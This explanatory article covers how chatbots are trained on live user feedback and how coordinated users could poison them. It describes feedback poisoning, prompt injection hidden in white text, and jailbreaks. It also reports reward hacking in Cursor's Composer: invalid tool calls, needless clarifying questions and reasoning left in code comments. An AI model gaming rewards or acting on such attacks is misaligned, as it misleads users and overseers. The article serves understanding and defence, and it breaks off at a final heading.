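# Training Chatbots on Live User Feedback, and How Coordinated Users Can Steer Them

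## How can a conversation with a chatbot change the chatbot?

Training on live feedback means changing a chatbot or coding assistant using signals from its users. The company that runs the system can record what users ask, what the system answers and what users do next, and can train the system on those records within hours or months. Someone who presses a thumbs-up button or accepts a suggested line of code may therefore influence how the system later answers other people. Most people do this without thinking about it, but some may do it deliberately, alone or in groups, to change what the system tells everyone else.

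A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude combines a large language model, which produces the text, with an application that displays the conversation, keeps records and sends the model its input. The model consists largely of *weights*, which OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes as large sets of numbers. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word in millions of sentences, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its answers. All users of a given version share one set of weights. The weights produce probabilities rather than fixed replies, so the same question can produce different answers, and users can prefer one answer to another.

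Suppose a user wants a chatbot to tell people that the wag is an animal from the African jungle and likes eating apples. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) invented this animal in *LLM Hypnosis* to study whether users can plant a false fact in a language model using only prompts and votes. How well this works depends on where in the system the claim ends up, and there are four possibilities.

### Where a message can have a lasting effect

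**The current conversation.** A user tells a chatbot that wags live in the jungle and eat apples. The application adds the sentence to the transcript and sends the whole transcript to the model, usually with standing instructions from the company (the *system prompt*). All this text is the model's *context*. If the user then asks what to feed a wag, the model may well answer "apples", even though its weights have not changed. No other user sees the effect, and it ends with the conversation, because each new session starts afresh (University of Sydney, 2025).

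**Persistent memory.** Many chatbots also store text between conversations and read it back later. If a user mentions being vegetarian, for example, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to take that into account in every later chat. A stored note that the user keeps wags would work the same way. The application would add it to the context of next week's conversation, and the chatbot would use it in its answers. OpenAI keeps such saved memories until the user deletes them, even if the user deletes the chat they came from. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process, in use since April 2025, that picks out useful information from a user's chat history without being asked. Switching memory off does not delete old chats, and ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if the user switches it back on, according to OpenAI's help pages.

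Memory can therefore last for years, but it normally affects only one account. Memory pools that several users share are an exception. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the ways information can leak from one person's session into another's.

**Text that the system retrieves.** A chatbot with a search tool can fetch web pages or company documents while it answers and add passages from them to the context. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, tells the model to search the web when a user asks about events after January 2025, because its training gives it no reliable knowledge of them. Our user could publish a page about wags. Anyone whose question led the system to that page might then read about the apples, as long as the page stayed online and the search tool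 kept finding it. An ordinary chat does not create such a page, but some applications let the model write to the document store from which it later retrieves, and there a conversation can reach other people directly. Attackers can exploit both memory and retrieved text even if nobody retrains the model.

If the company trains the model on the conversation, the claim about wags can alter the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes every answer. The change affects everyone who uses that version and lasts until further training undoes it or the company goes back to an earlier version. It is also much harder to find than a saved memory, which the user can read and delete, because no single weight contains the sentence "wags eat apples".

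### Why a chatbot does not learn at once from each chat

A chatbot's weights do not change during a conversation. The common belief that it learns from every conversation as it happens is understandable, because it uses a correction for the rest of the conversation and, with memory switched on, in later ones too. In May 2025, Claude's system prompt, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, instructed the model to tell unhappy users that it "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation" and that they could press the thumbs-down button to send feedback to Anthropic. That feedback changes the model only if the company later trains on it.

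Conversations can still affect a chatbot through later training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. An opt-out covers only new conversations. OpenAI does not train on "Temporary Chat" conversations or, by default, on data from its business products. The claim about wags could thus enter a training set if the user typed it into a personal account, but by default it would not if they typed it into a company's account. Even for personal accounts, OpenAI says only that it *may* use the content, so a single chat may well have no effect on the weights.

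### From a vote to a new version of the model

The process starts with the *interaction log*, the stored record of prompts, responses and user actions. In the wag example, one entry might contain the question "What is a wag?", the answer that it is a jungle animal, and a thumbs-up. Hillel and colleagues write such an entry as a triple (*x*, *y*, *f*), where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response and *f* is the feedback.

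Feedback comes in two kinds. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a vote or a choice between two answers shown side by side. *Implicit feedback* is a judgement the company infers from behaviour. A programmer who keeps a suggested edit presumably found it useful, and a user who writes "no, wags are real" was presumably unhappy with the last answer. Implicit signals are far more common, because every user produces them and few users vote, but someone has to decide what each action means. A user who asks the same question again may have disliked the answer, or may have lost the window. Explicit votes are also ambiguous, because a thumbs-up applies to the whole response. Training then makes every word of it more likely, including a sentence about apples that the voter may never have noticed.

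One way developers can use these labels is to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people will rate a response. The next step is *reinforcement learning*, in which the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can score answers to questions no user voted on, so a few votes in favour of wags might raise the scores of other confident claims about unknown animals.

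A company combines several reward signals, and the weight it gives each one shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a GPT-4o update that went wrong, lists among the company's concerns whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For that update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The account does not explain how OpenAI turned individual votes into a score.

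Developers can also skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels. *Preference tuning*, in the sense used here, covers both approaches: it makes responses that people rated well more likely and responses that they rated badly less likely. The direct methods compare the model in training with a copy from before the training began. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, they compute

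*r*(*x*, *y*) = log [ π_new(*y* | *x*) / π_old(*y* | *x*) ],

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*. Say the old copy describes the wag as a jungle animal 5% of the time. If training raises this to 10%, *r* is log 2, or about 0.69. If training lowers it to 2.5%, *r* is about −0.69.

Hillel and colleagues test two methods that use this quantity. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs, a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and it widens the gap between their two values of *r*. The push weakens as the gap grows. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single responses with a like or a dislike, which is what a thumbs button supplies. It raises *r* for liked responses and lowers it for disliked ones, measured against a baseline for how far the model as a whole has moved from the old copy. Neither formula has a term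 for truth, so if the answer about the jungle animal is labeled good, training makes it more probable whether or not it is true.

The result is a new *checkpoint*, a saved version of the weights that the company can test, release or restore. Before release, OpenAI ran its candidate checkpoints through automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and safety, and had experienced staff talk to them. It then gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared it with the existing model in an A/B test. Users' votes were again one of the measures. Votes could therefore change the weights during training and later influence which checkpoint everyone received. A test of mathematics or coding would be unlikely to reveal that a model had acquired a new belief about an obscure animal such as the wag, so someone would have to think to ask about it.

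A company that keeps old checkpoints can reverse a bad change to the weights fairly quickly once it notices the problem. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter its users, it took about 24 hours to restore the previous version.

Companies update their models at very different rates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, each combining many separately tested changes. With such batches, a user's vote may take months to affect the weights, if it does at all. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has updated its Composer model about every five hours, and Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 Twitter chatbot, changed as people talked to it. A slow cycle gives a company time to inspect the data before training on it. In a fast cycle, users can see whether an attempt to change the model worked and try again the same day.

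### Feedback poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection

*Feedback poisoning* means supplying prompts, votes or conversations so that later training changes the model in the way the attacker wants. People easily confuse it with two better-known attacks, because all three can begin with someone typing unusual messages into a chat window.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. In a *jailbreak*, the system's own user tries to get round the restrictions on what the model may write, which requires only the ability to send prompts. For example, if a company had forbidden its chatbot to present invented animals as real, a user might get it to do so by asking it to play a character who has no rules. This would not change the model that other users talk to.

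In *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or another text that the model will read while it works for a user. The page about wags might contain an instruction for any AI system, in white letters on a white background, to recommend wags as pets. A person who asks only for a summary of the page would then also get the recommendation. The attack is possible because the model receives instructions and data together as one stretch of text. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and uses *direct* prompt injection for cases where the instructions come from the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* keeps the term for attacks by third parties, which is the clearer use here. Neither kind changes the model's weights.

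Feedback poisoning changes a chatbot's weights, so it takes effect only after the next round of training. Zhang and colleagues, who treat it as a form of "live data poisoning", give the example of a travel assistant that learns from ratings. An attacker uses a network of automated accounts to give the assistant five stars whenever it picks a particular fraudulent flight seller and one star when it picks an honest one, until it starts recommending the fraudulent seller to other customers. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that an attacker needs little access to the system.

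NIST classifies poisoning as an attack that requires control over training data, and says this requirement makes it difficult to mount in the real world. That is a fair description when a model's developers choose all the training examples. Training on live feedback makes this control easier to get, because anyone with an account can contribute a few examples. The control is still partial, because in the setting that Hillel and colleagues study, the attacker chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model always writes the response. The user who wants to promote wags must therefore get the model to say that wags exist before rewarding it for saying so.

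Jailbreaking and poisoning can also overlap. A jailbreak that affects one conversation may become training data if the user gives the forbidden answer a thumbs-up and the company trains on the log. It is poisoning if the user intends to change the model. The log doesn't show that intention, because a user who sincerely believed in wags and voted for the same answer would leave exactly the same entry.

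## How do companies train on their users, and what do they gain?

Most companies that run chatbots say only that they may train on conversations. Cursor and Meta have explained in more detail how they turn users' actions into changes to a model. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described live training for two products. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer carries out whole tasks on instruction. Meta has described an experiment with its Meta AI chatbot that used heart reactions as a reward. All three accounts report gains, which the companies measured themselves.

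### Cursor Tab: rewarding accepted suggestions

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab feature predicts what they will do next. If the prediction seems reliable enough, the editor displays it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025), the company's own account, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor therefore has a very large supply of implicit feedback and does not need to ask users for ratings.

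Wrong suggestions distract people. Even a perfect model would often lack the information to tell what a programmer intends, and in those cases it should show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, once used a separate filter to hold back suggestions. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that this filter was a small statistical model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing suggestions that people would reject.

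To do this, its engineers gave each outcome a number, the reward. In their simplified example, they want Tab to make a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the probability that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

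This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. If users accept 40 out of 100 suggestions, the accepted ones earn 30 points and the 60 rejected ones lose 15, for a net gain of 15. If users accept only 20, the suggestions earn 15 points and lose 20, so showing nothing would have been better. The same method works for any threshold *t*, with a reward of 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to other places in the code and suggest more there.

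The training method is a *policy gradient*. "Policy" is the technical word for the model's way of choosing actions, and the gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward rises. The standard formula is

gradient of the average reward = average of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) × gradient of log π(*a* | *s*) ],

where *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is the action the model took, *R* is the reward and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes that action in that state. In practice, the training program works out for each recorded suggestion which change to the weights would make it more likely. It moves the weights that way if the user accepted the suggestion and the opposite way if the user rejected it. The model has to behave somewhat randomly for this to work, since otherwise it would never try the alternatives.

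The formula averages over the actions of the model being trained, so the method needs *on-policy data*, meaning data that the same version of the model generated. Suppose that in some situation the old version made suggestion A half the time and suggestion B half the time, and the updated version makes suggestion A 90% of the time. The old log still gives B half the weight, and it contains no reactions to suggestions that only the new version would make. Engineers can correct for the changed proportions, but the corrections become unreliable once the versions differ a lot, and they can't supply the missing reactions.

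Cursor gives each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions to it before the next training step, so those reactions help shape the next version. In 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours per checkpoint.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, but its accept rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Cursor does not give the accept rate itself, but suppose users accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions. They would then accept about 303 of the new model's 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Programmers would get about as much useful code as before, with fewer interruptions. The reward was designed to raise the accept rate, so the increase shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the accepted code was better.

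There is little outside confirmation. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the developers of the reinforcement-learning framework RLinf, describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method. The developers did not have enough real users, so they had another language model grade the code suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average grade from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model about twenty times its size. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can improve code suggestions, but it is not evidence of how programmers would react to them.

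A company can also reduce unwanted suggestions without live training. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft model that does much the same job as Tab. A language model judges each suggestion during reinforcement learning, so users' reactions do not enter the reward directly. The developers run candidate checkpoints through 19 test cases, then larger benchmarks, and let staff and human evaluators try the best ones. After these checks, they run a randomized experiment on a small fraction of users, usually for at least seven days.

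Stopping the editor from repeating ignored suggestions cut the number of suggestions each user dismissed by 22.4%, with no change to the model. In another experiment, a new model and new editor settings together cut dismissals per user by 10.1%, but the developers say this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Cursor reports no significance tests for either of its products, so it is hard to know how much of its gains could be due to chance.

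### Cursor Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer works on longer tasks. A programmer might ask it to fix a bug, and it will read files, run commands and edit the code. Developers usually train such coding agents in simulated environments, where the model works on a copy of a software project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate the person.

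The cycle begins when software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards. The training program then adjusts all of the model's weights. The new checkpoint must pass the *release gate*, a set of tests, before users receive it. One of these tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. If the checkpoint does not do significantly worse than before, Cursor releases it and begins the next cycle with users' responses to the new version.

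The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. The signal is still noisy, and making progress requires large batches of sessions. Older data would also increase the chance of pushing a behavior past the point where more of it helps.

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which different users received different versions. It reports that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not give the number of users, the margins of error or the length of the test. Part of the reward comes from the model's edits, so the increase in edits that stayed may be close to something Cursor was directly training for. The drop in complaints is perhaps more informative, although people can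 also stop complaining because they give up.

These improvements are modest, and live feedback is only one part of how Cursor builds the model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes additional training on code followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, which together raised the CursorBench score from 36.0 for the starting model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to 61.3. These scores and the live-feedback figures measure different things, but they suggest that most of the model's ability comes from training that does not depend on live users. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company still uses real interactions as rewards and ships an improved checkpoint several times a day.

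Cursor expects feedback to change as people give agents longer tasks. Users now usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. If they leave an agent to work for several hours, they will respond less often, but will judge a finished piece of work each time. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Everyone's feedback currently goes into a shared model, but these versions would deliberately give a group of users its own influence on a model.

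### Reward hacking in Composer

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model doesn't have to plan this, because reinforcement learning makes any behavior that scores well more likely, even a useless one. Cursor found two examples in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid calls. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A failed attempt with valid calls brought a negative reward, while an invalid call brought no reward, positive or negative, so each round of training shifted some probability toward invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as bad.

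The other hack was harder to recognize because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Composer began asking them when an edit was risky, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Because of a quirk in the reward, nothing pushed the model back towards editing once it was asking too many questions, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply.

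Tab's simplified reward illustrates how this can happen. Showing no suggestion earns 0, which is better than showing one that will probably fail. Similarly, if an agent earns 0 for asking a question and less than 0 for a bad edit, it scores best by asking whenever an edit is difficult, even if the instruction was clear. Cursor changed the reward function to stabilize the rate of editing.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit every step between the user's action and the reward. But they argue that it also makes hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the problem. Real users want to get their work done and will object when the model cheats, so each hack, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report".

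Cursor's own examples give this argument only limited support. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken tool calls, so users' opinions of them had no effect on the reward. The post does not say how the company discovered that problem, but it does say that monitoring revealed the excess of questions. The accompanying chart tracks the percentage of responses with edits, which staff can also monitor in a simulation.

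They did so during the training of Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how the model, in simulated sessions, started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. The developers noticed this while monitoring the training and added rewards to correct it. Users may still notice problems that no one thought to monitor, which would be an advantage of live training, but neither of Cursor's two examples shows users doing this.

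### Meta: training on heart reactions

A programmer will usually find out whether a code edit works, but a reaction in a general chatbot may only show that someone liked the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tested a reward based on such reactions on Meta AI users. A user can press and hold on a message and choose a heart, which the researchers call a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

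The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users who hearted a 10-percentage-point larger share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up votes, the odds were 5% higher. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often.

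Next, they trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict the probability that a message would receive a heart. They used one million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Hearts are so rare that the researchers over-represented them, at 10% of the examples. They counted all the other messages as negative, although most of the people who received them had not reacted. The researchers did not filter the data heavily and kept adversarial examples, relying on a separate safety reward to limit the damage.

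Developers commonly train reward models on pairs of answers to the same question, but Meta's data has no such pairs. To see how much this matters, the researchers removed one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only 3% less accurate at predicting which answers people preferred. A company with enough votes on single answers can therefore learn a lot from them.

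P[Love] predicted hearts quite well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the live heart rate. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be strong. None of the ten had been trained directly for hearts. The researchers suggest using the score as part of a release gate, alongside tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it mainly measures positive tone.

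They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's language model. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best, and training made that answer more likely. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The three versions differed only in the weight on P[Love]. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one version and tested each version on about a million prompts.

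| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The percentage increases in hearts look large because users rarely give them. A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The moderate version received about 97 additional hearts per million messages, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, while Meta assigned whole users to each version and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The gain from the aggressive version is much more certain.

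As hearts rose, the helpfulness score fell by about 5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. This score is only an estimate, produced by a reward model trained on expert judgements. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with these figures, at least for the aggressive version. They later describe the loss of helpfulness as a trade-off that seems unavoidable.

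The conflict with safety arises partly because people seldom give hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so P[Love] gives some proper refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter out the examples that caused this, with little success. P[Love] was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual conversation, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. This may well please people who want company, but someone who asks a medical question needs a correct answer.

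The aggressive version also began to overuse sign-offs such as "bye, sending love!". People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. In one example, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The moderate version also used "bye" more often, but the researchers did not see it repeat itself in this way. When one user greeted the moderate version partway through a conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

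A release gate based only on P[Love] would probably not have stopped the sign-offs, since they earned high scores from that same model. In the experiment, the researchers limited the problem by giving P[Love] a smaller weight. They suggest that future training could count the P[Love] score only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not in the middle of a conversation.

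### What companies say about ordinary conversations

Cursor's loops and Meta's experiment are disclosed uses of live feedback. For most other chatbots, the public evidence is privacy policies, which set out what a company may do with conversations but usually not how it does it. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all allow training on at least some consumer conversations.

OpenAI lets users of personal accounts opt out of training by switching off a setting named "Improve the model for everyone". But according to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, if a user later presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even though the user may think they are rating only that response.

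Anthropic's current policy, set out in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025), lets users of its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may use their data to improve Claude. The policy covers programming sessions in Claude Code from those accounts, but not commercial services or use through the API, the interface for software developers. If users agree, which Anthropic calls opting in, the company can keep the data for five years. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, by contrast, lists Claude among the chatbots that train on consumer conversations unless people opt out. Both descriptions have some basis, because users had to accept or decline the new terms, but those who do not want to take part must switch the setting off.

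Incognito chats stay out of the training data even when the setting is on. As at OpenAI, rating a conversation is a separate way for it to enter the training data. When someone uses the thumbs buttons, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for training. It removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback. This protects privacy but could make it harder to tell later that many ratings came from one account, unless the company checks beforehand.

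Google trains its AI models on saved activity from its Gemini chatbot while a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying help pages as of August 2026. Engadget reports that the setting is on by default. Human reviewers also read some of the chats, and Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years. If the setting is off, Google does not use new chats to improve its models unless the user submits feedback. It collects that feedback along with the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any uploaded files. Google does not train on temporary chats.

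Until recently, anyone who wanted to keep a chat history in Gemini also had to let Google train on it. Google has since announced separate settings for the two in *We're updating controls in the Gemini app*. If users turn their history off, Google will store their future chats for about two months, up from 72 hours. Google says the longer period is for safety.

Meta offers the least choice. Engadget reports that people in the United States cannot opt out of training on their conversations with Meta AI. People in the UK and the EU can object through a form in Meta's privacy center. Since December 2025, Meta has also used these conversations to target ads.

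Many users probably do not know about these defaults. In *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, says that setting names like "Improve the model for everyone" appeal to people's sense of social good and obscure what the companies are doing. Someone who wants to influence a model has no reason to opt out. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they can submit a conversation for possible training by rating it.

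A company can use conversations in many ways without treating users' ratings as a reward, so these policies don't show that every company runs a loop like Cursor's. Google's reviewers, for example, judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google then uses to improve its models. Anthropic says the data it collects will help its systems detect harmful content and help future models write code and reason. Neither company explains in its policy how much weight it gives a thumbs-up, or whether it uses one as a reward. OpenAI has disclosed one case in which it did use votes directly as a reward, the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

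## Where does feedback from sincere users mislead a model?

Training on feedback can make a model worse even when nobody is trying to change it. People sometimes complain about a correct answer or thank the chatbot for a wrong one. They may also prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

### What ordinary conversations contain

WildChat is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, from users who received free access in return for sharing their chats. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat and used a language model to classify each user's next message. About 82% of these messages contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. A company that relies on such messages will therefore learn much more about what annoyed people than about what they liked.

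The researchers checked 200 of these labels by hand. Most of the messages without feedback were new requests. The classifier was usually right about the complaints, but some were unjustified because the user had asked for something the model was right to refuse.

Peng and colleagues then used WildChat to build a dataset of about 186,000 rated responses and trained reward models on it. They used a language model to find unjustified complaints about refusals and corrected the roughly 572 affected labels, about 0.3% of the data. When they trained without these corrections, the smaller reward model learned to rate refusals lower in general. Its score fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test questions where it should prefer a refusal, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless questions where it should prefer a helpful answer.

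These few labels probably had a large effect because the data contained little else about refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) estimates that fewer than 1% of the responses in WildChat are refusals. If a user complains about a wrong date, the reward model also learns what a good factual answer looks like from thousands of other conversations. It has far fewer examples to offset a complaint about a refusal.

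Liu and colleagues also found much more feedback in WildChat than the 18% in Peng's sample. In 34 conversations they labeled by hand, 30 of the users' first follow-up messages contained feedback. The difference probably comes mostly from how they define feedback. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased question or a request for missing information as negative feedback, so a user who asks for a label on a chart's axis counts as giving negative feedback on the chart.

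Software that labels the feedback adds its own mistakes. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in whole conversations, it missed almost two thirds. The larger model that Peng's team used seems to have done better, though it only had to sort feedback into three broad categories.

Praise can also mislead a model. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts, both in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where visitors compare chatbots. When they read these prompts, they saw that users often praised the model for answering a request it should have refused, and that many of the praised prompts in LMSYS were jailbreak attempts. These users were probably trying to get more out of the same conversation, but training on their praise would reward the model for complying.

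### When training on this feedback helps

Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on such conversations. One method was KTO, with praise counted as likes and complaints as dislikes. In another, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to users' prompts and trained the small models to imitate those answers. They tried this both with and without giving GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint about the old answer. The table gives the results for WildChat on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex ones. The two benchmarks use different scales.

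| Training data | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, long | Mistral, short | Mistral, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticized responses (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

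KTO improved Mistral, which had low scores to begin with, but it barely changed Vicuna's scores on short questions and slightly lowered them on long ones. Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers to random prompts, without any feedback, worked better than KTO in every comparison. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised scores on short questions and lowered them on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those statements less closely.

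Peng and colleagues had more success because they filtered the feedback first. The larger of their two reward models scored 69.7% on a test of recognizing correct answers despite misleading differences in style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. When they used their reward model to train a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The average barely moved when the model trained on answers prepared in advance instead of generating new ones during training, which fits Cursor's preference for on-policy data. The same amount of feedback was also more useful when it came from ten times as many people.

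Even a justified comment may not apply to other users. Someone might tell a chatbot that it got a fact wrong, ask for a kitchen analogy, and then request a poem about something else. The factual error would be a mistake in anyone's answer. The analogy may help this user and irritate the next one, and the poem has nothing to do with the quality of the original answer. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the comments in Peng's dataset into these three kinds. It classified only 19% as corrections that every good answer should satisfy, 43% as optional refinements, and 38% as giving no reliable direction for improving the answer.

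Li and colleagues trained the model's default behavior only on the corrections, and taught a separate add-on when to apply the optional refinements. When they instead trained the default behavior on both kinds of feedback, the share of test prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 69.7% to 67.6%. The loss is small, but it suggests that training on one user's taste can make a model slightly worse for others.

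Users can also be polite when a model fails. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with a very small model that shopped for simulated customers in an online store. Each night, the model trained on the attempts from that day that a judge had accepted as successful. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on a fixed exam rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

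Kongsilp then replaced this judge with a second language model that saw only the customer's reaction. In three of five runs, the shopping model's score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of these runs, the model had learned to stop buying anything because it had trained on one to three failed attempts after which the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left.

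An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, while the earlier judge mistook 15.8%. Four of five runs then stayed close to the best possible score for two weeks, but by day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures. The improved judge accepted only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp does not know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

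A judge of this kind cannot help when the user does not know what happened. In another experiment, the model worked in customer service, and customers could see the conversation but not the database where it changed their bookings and orders, so they sincerely thanked it for work it had not done. About 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. After training on this feedback, the larger of two models completed 4% of its exam tasks, down from 23%. Training on the true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so misleading thanks can explain only part of the fall. With three runs for each method, even the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

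Each of Kongsilp's models learned from very few examples, so a single mistake could do serious damage. A company with millions of users can average many reactions, but averaging reduces only random error. Suppose each vote equals the true quality of an answer plus a bias *b* that all voters share, plus a random error. If *n* people vote independently, the typical random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, while *b* stays the same. With 10,000 votes, accidental clicks hardly matter. But if most users cannot tell that a booking failed, or if most enjoy flattery, more votes will only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

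### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

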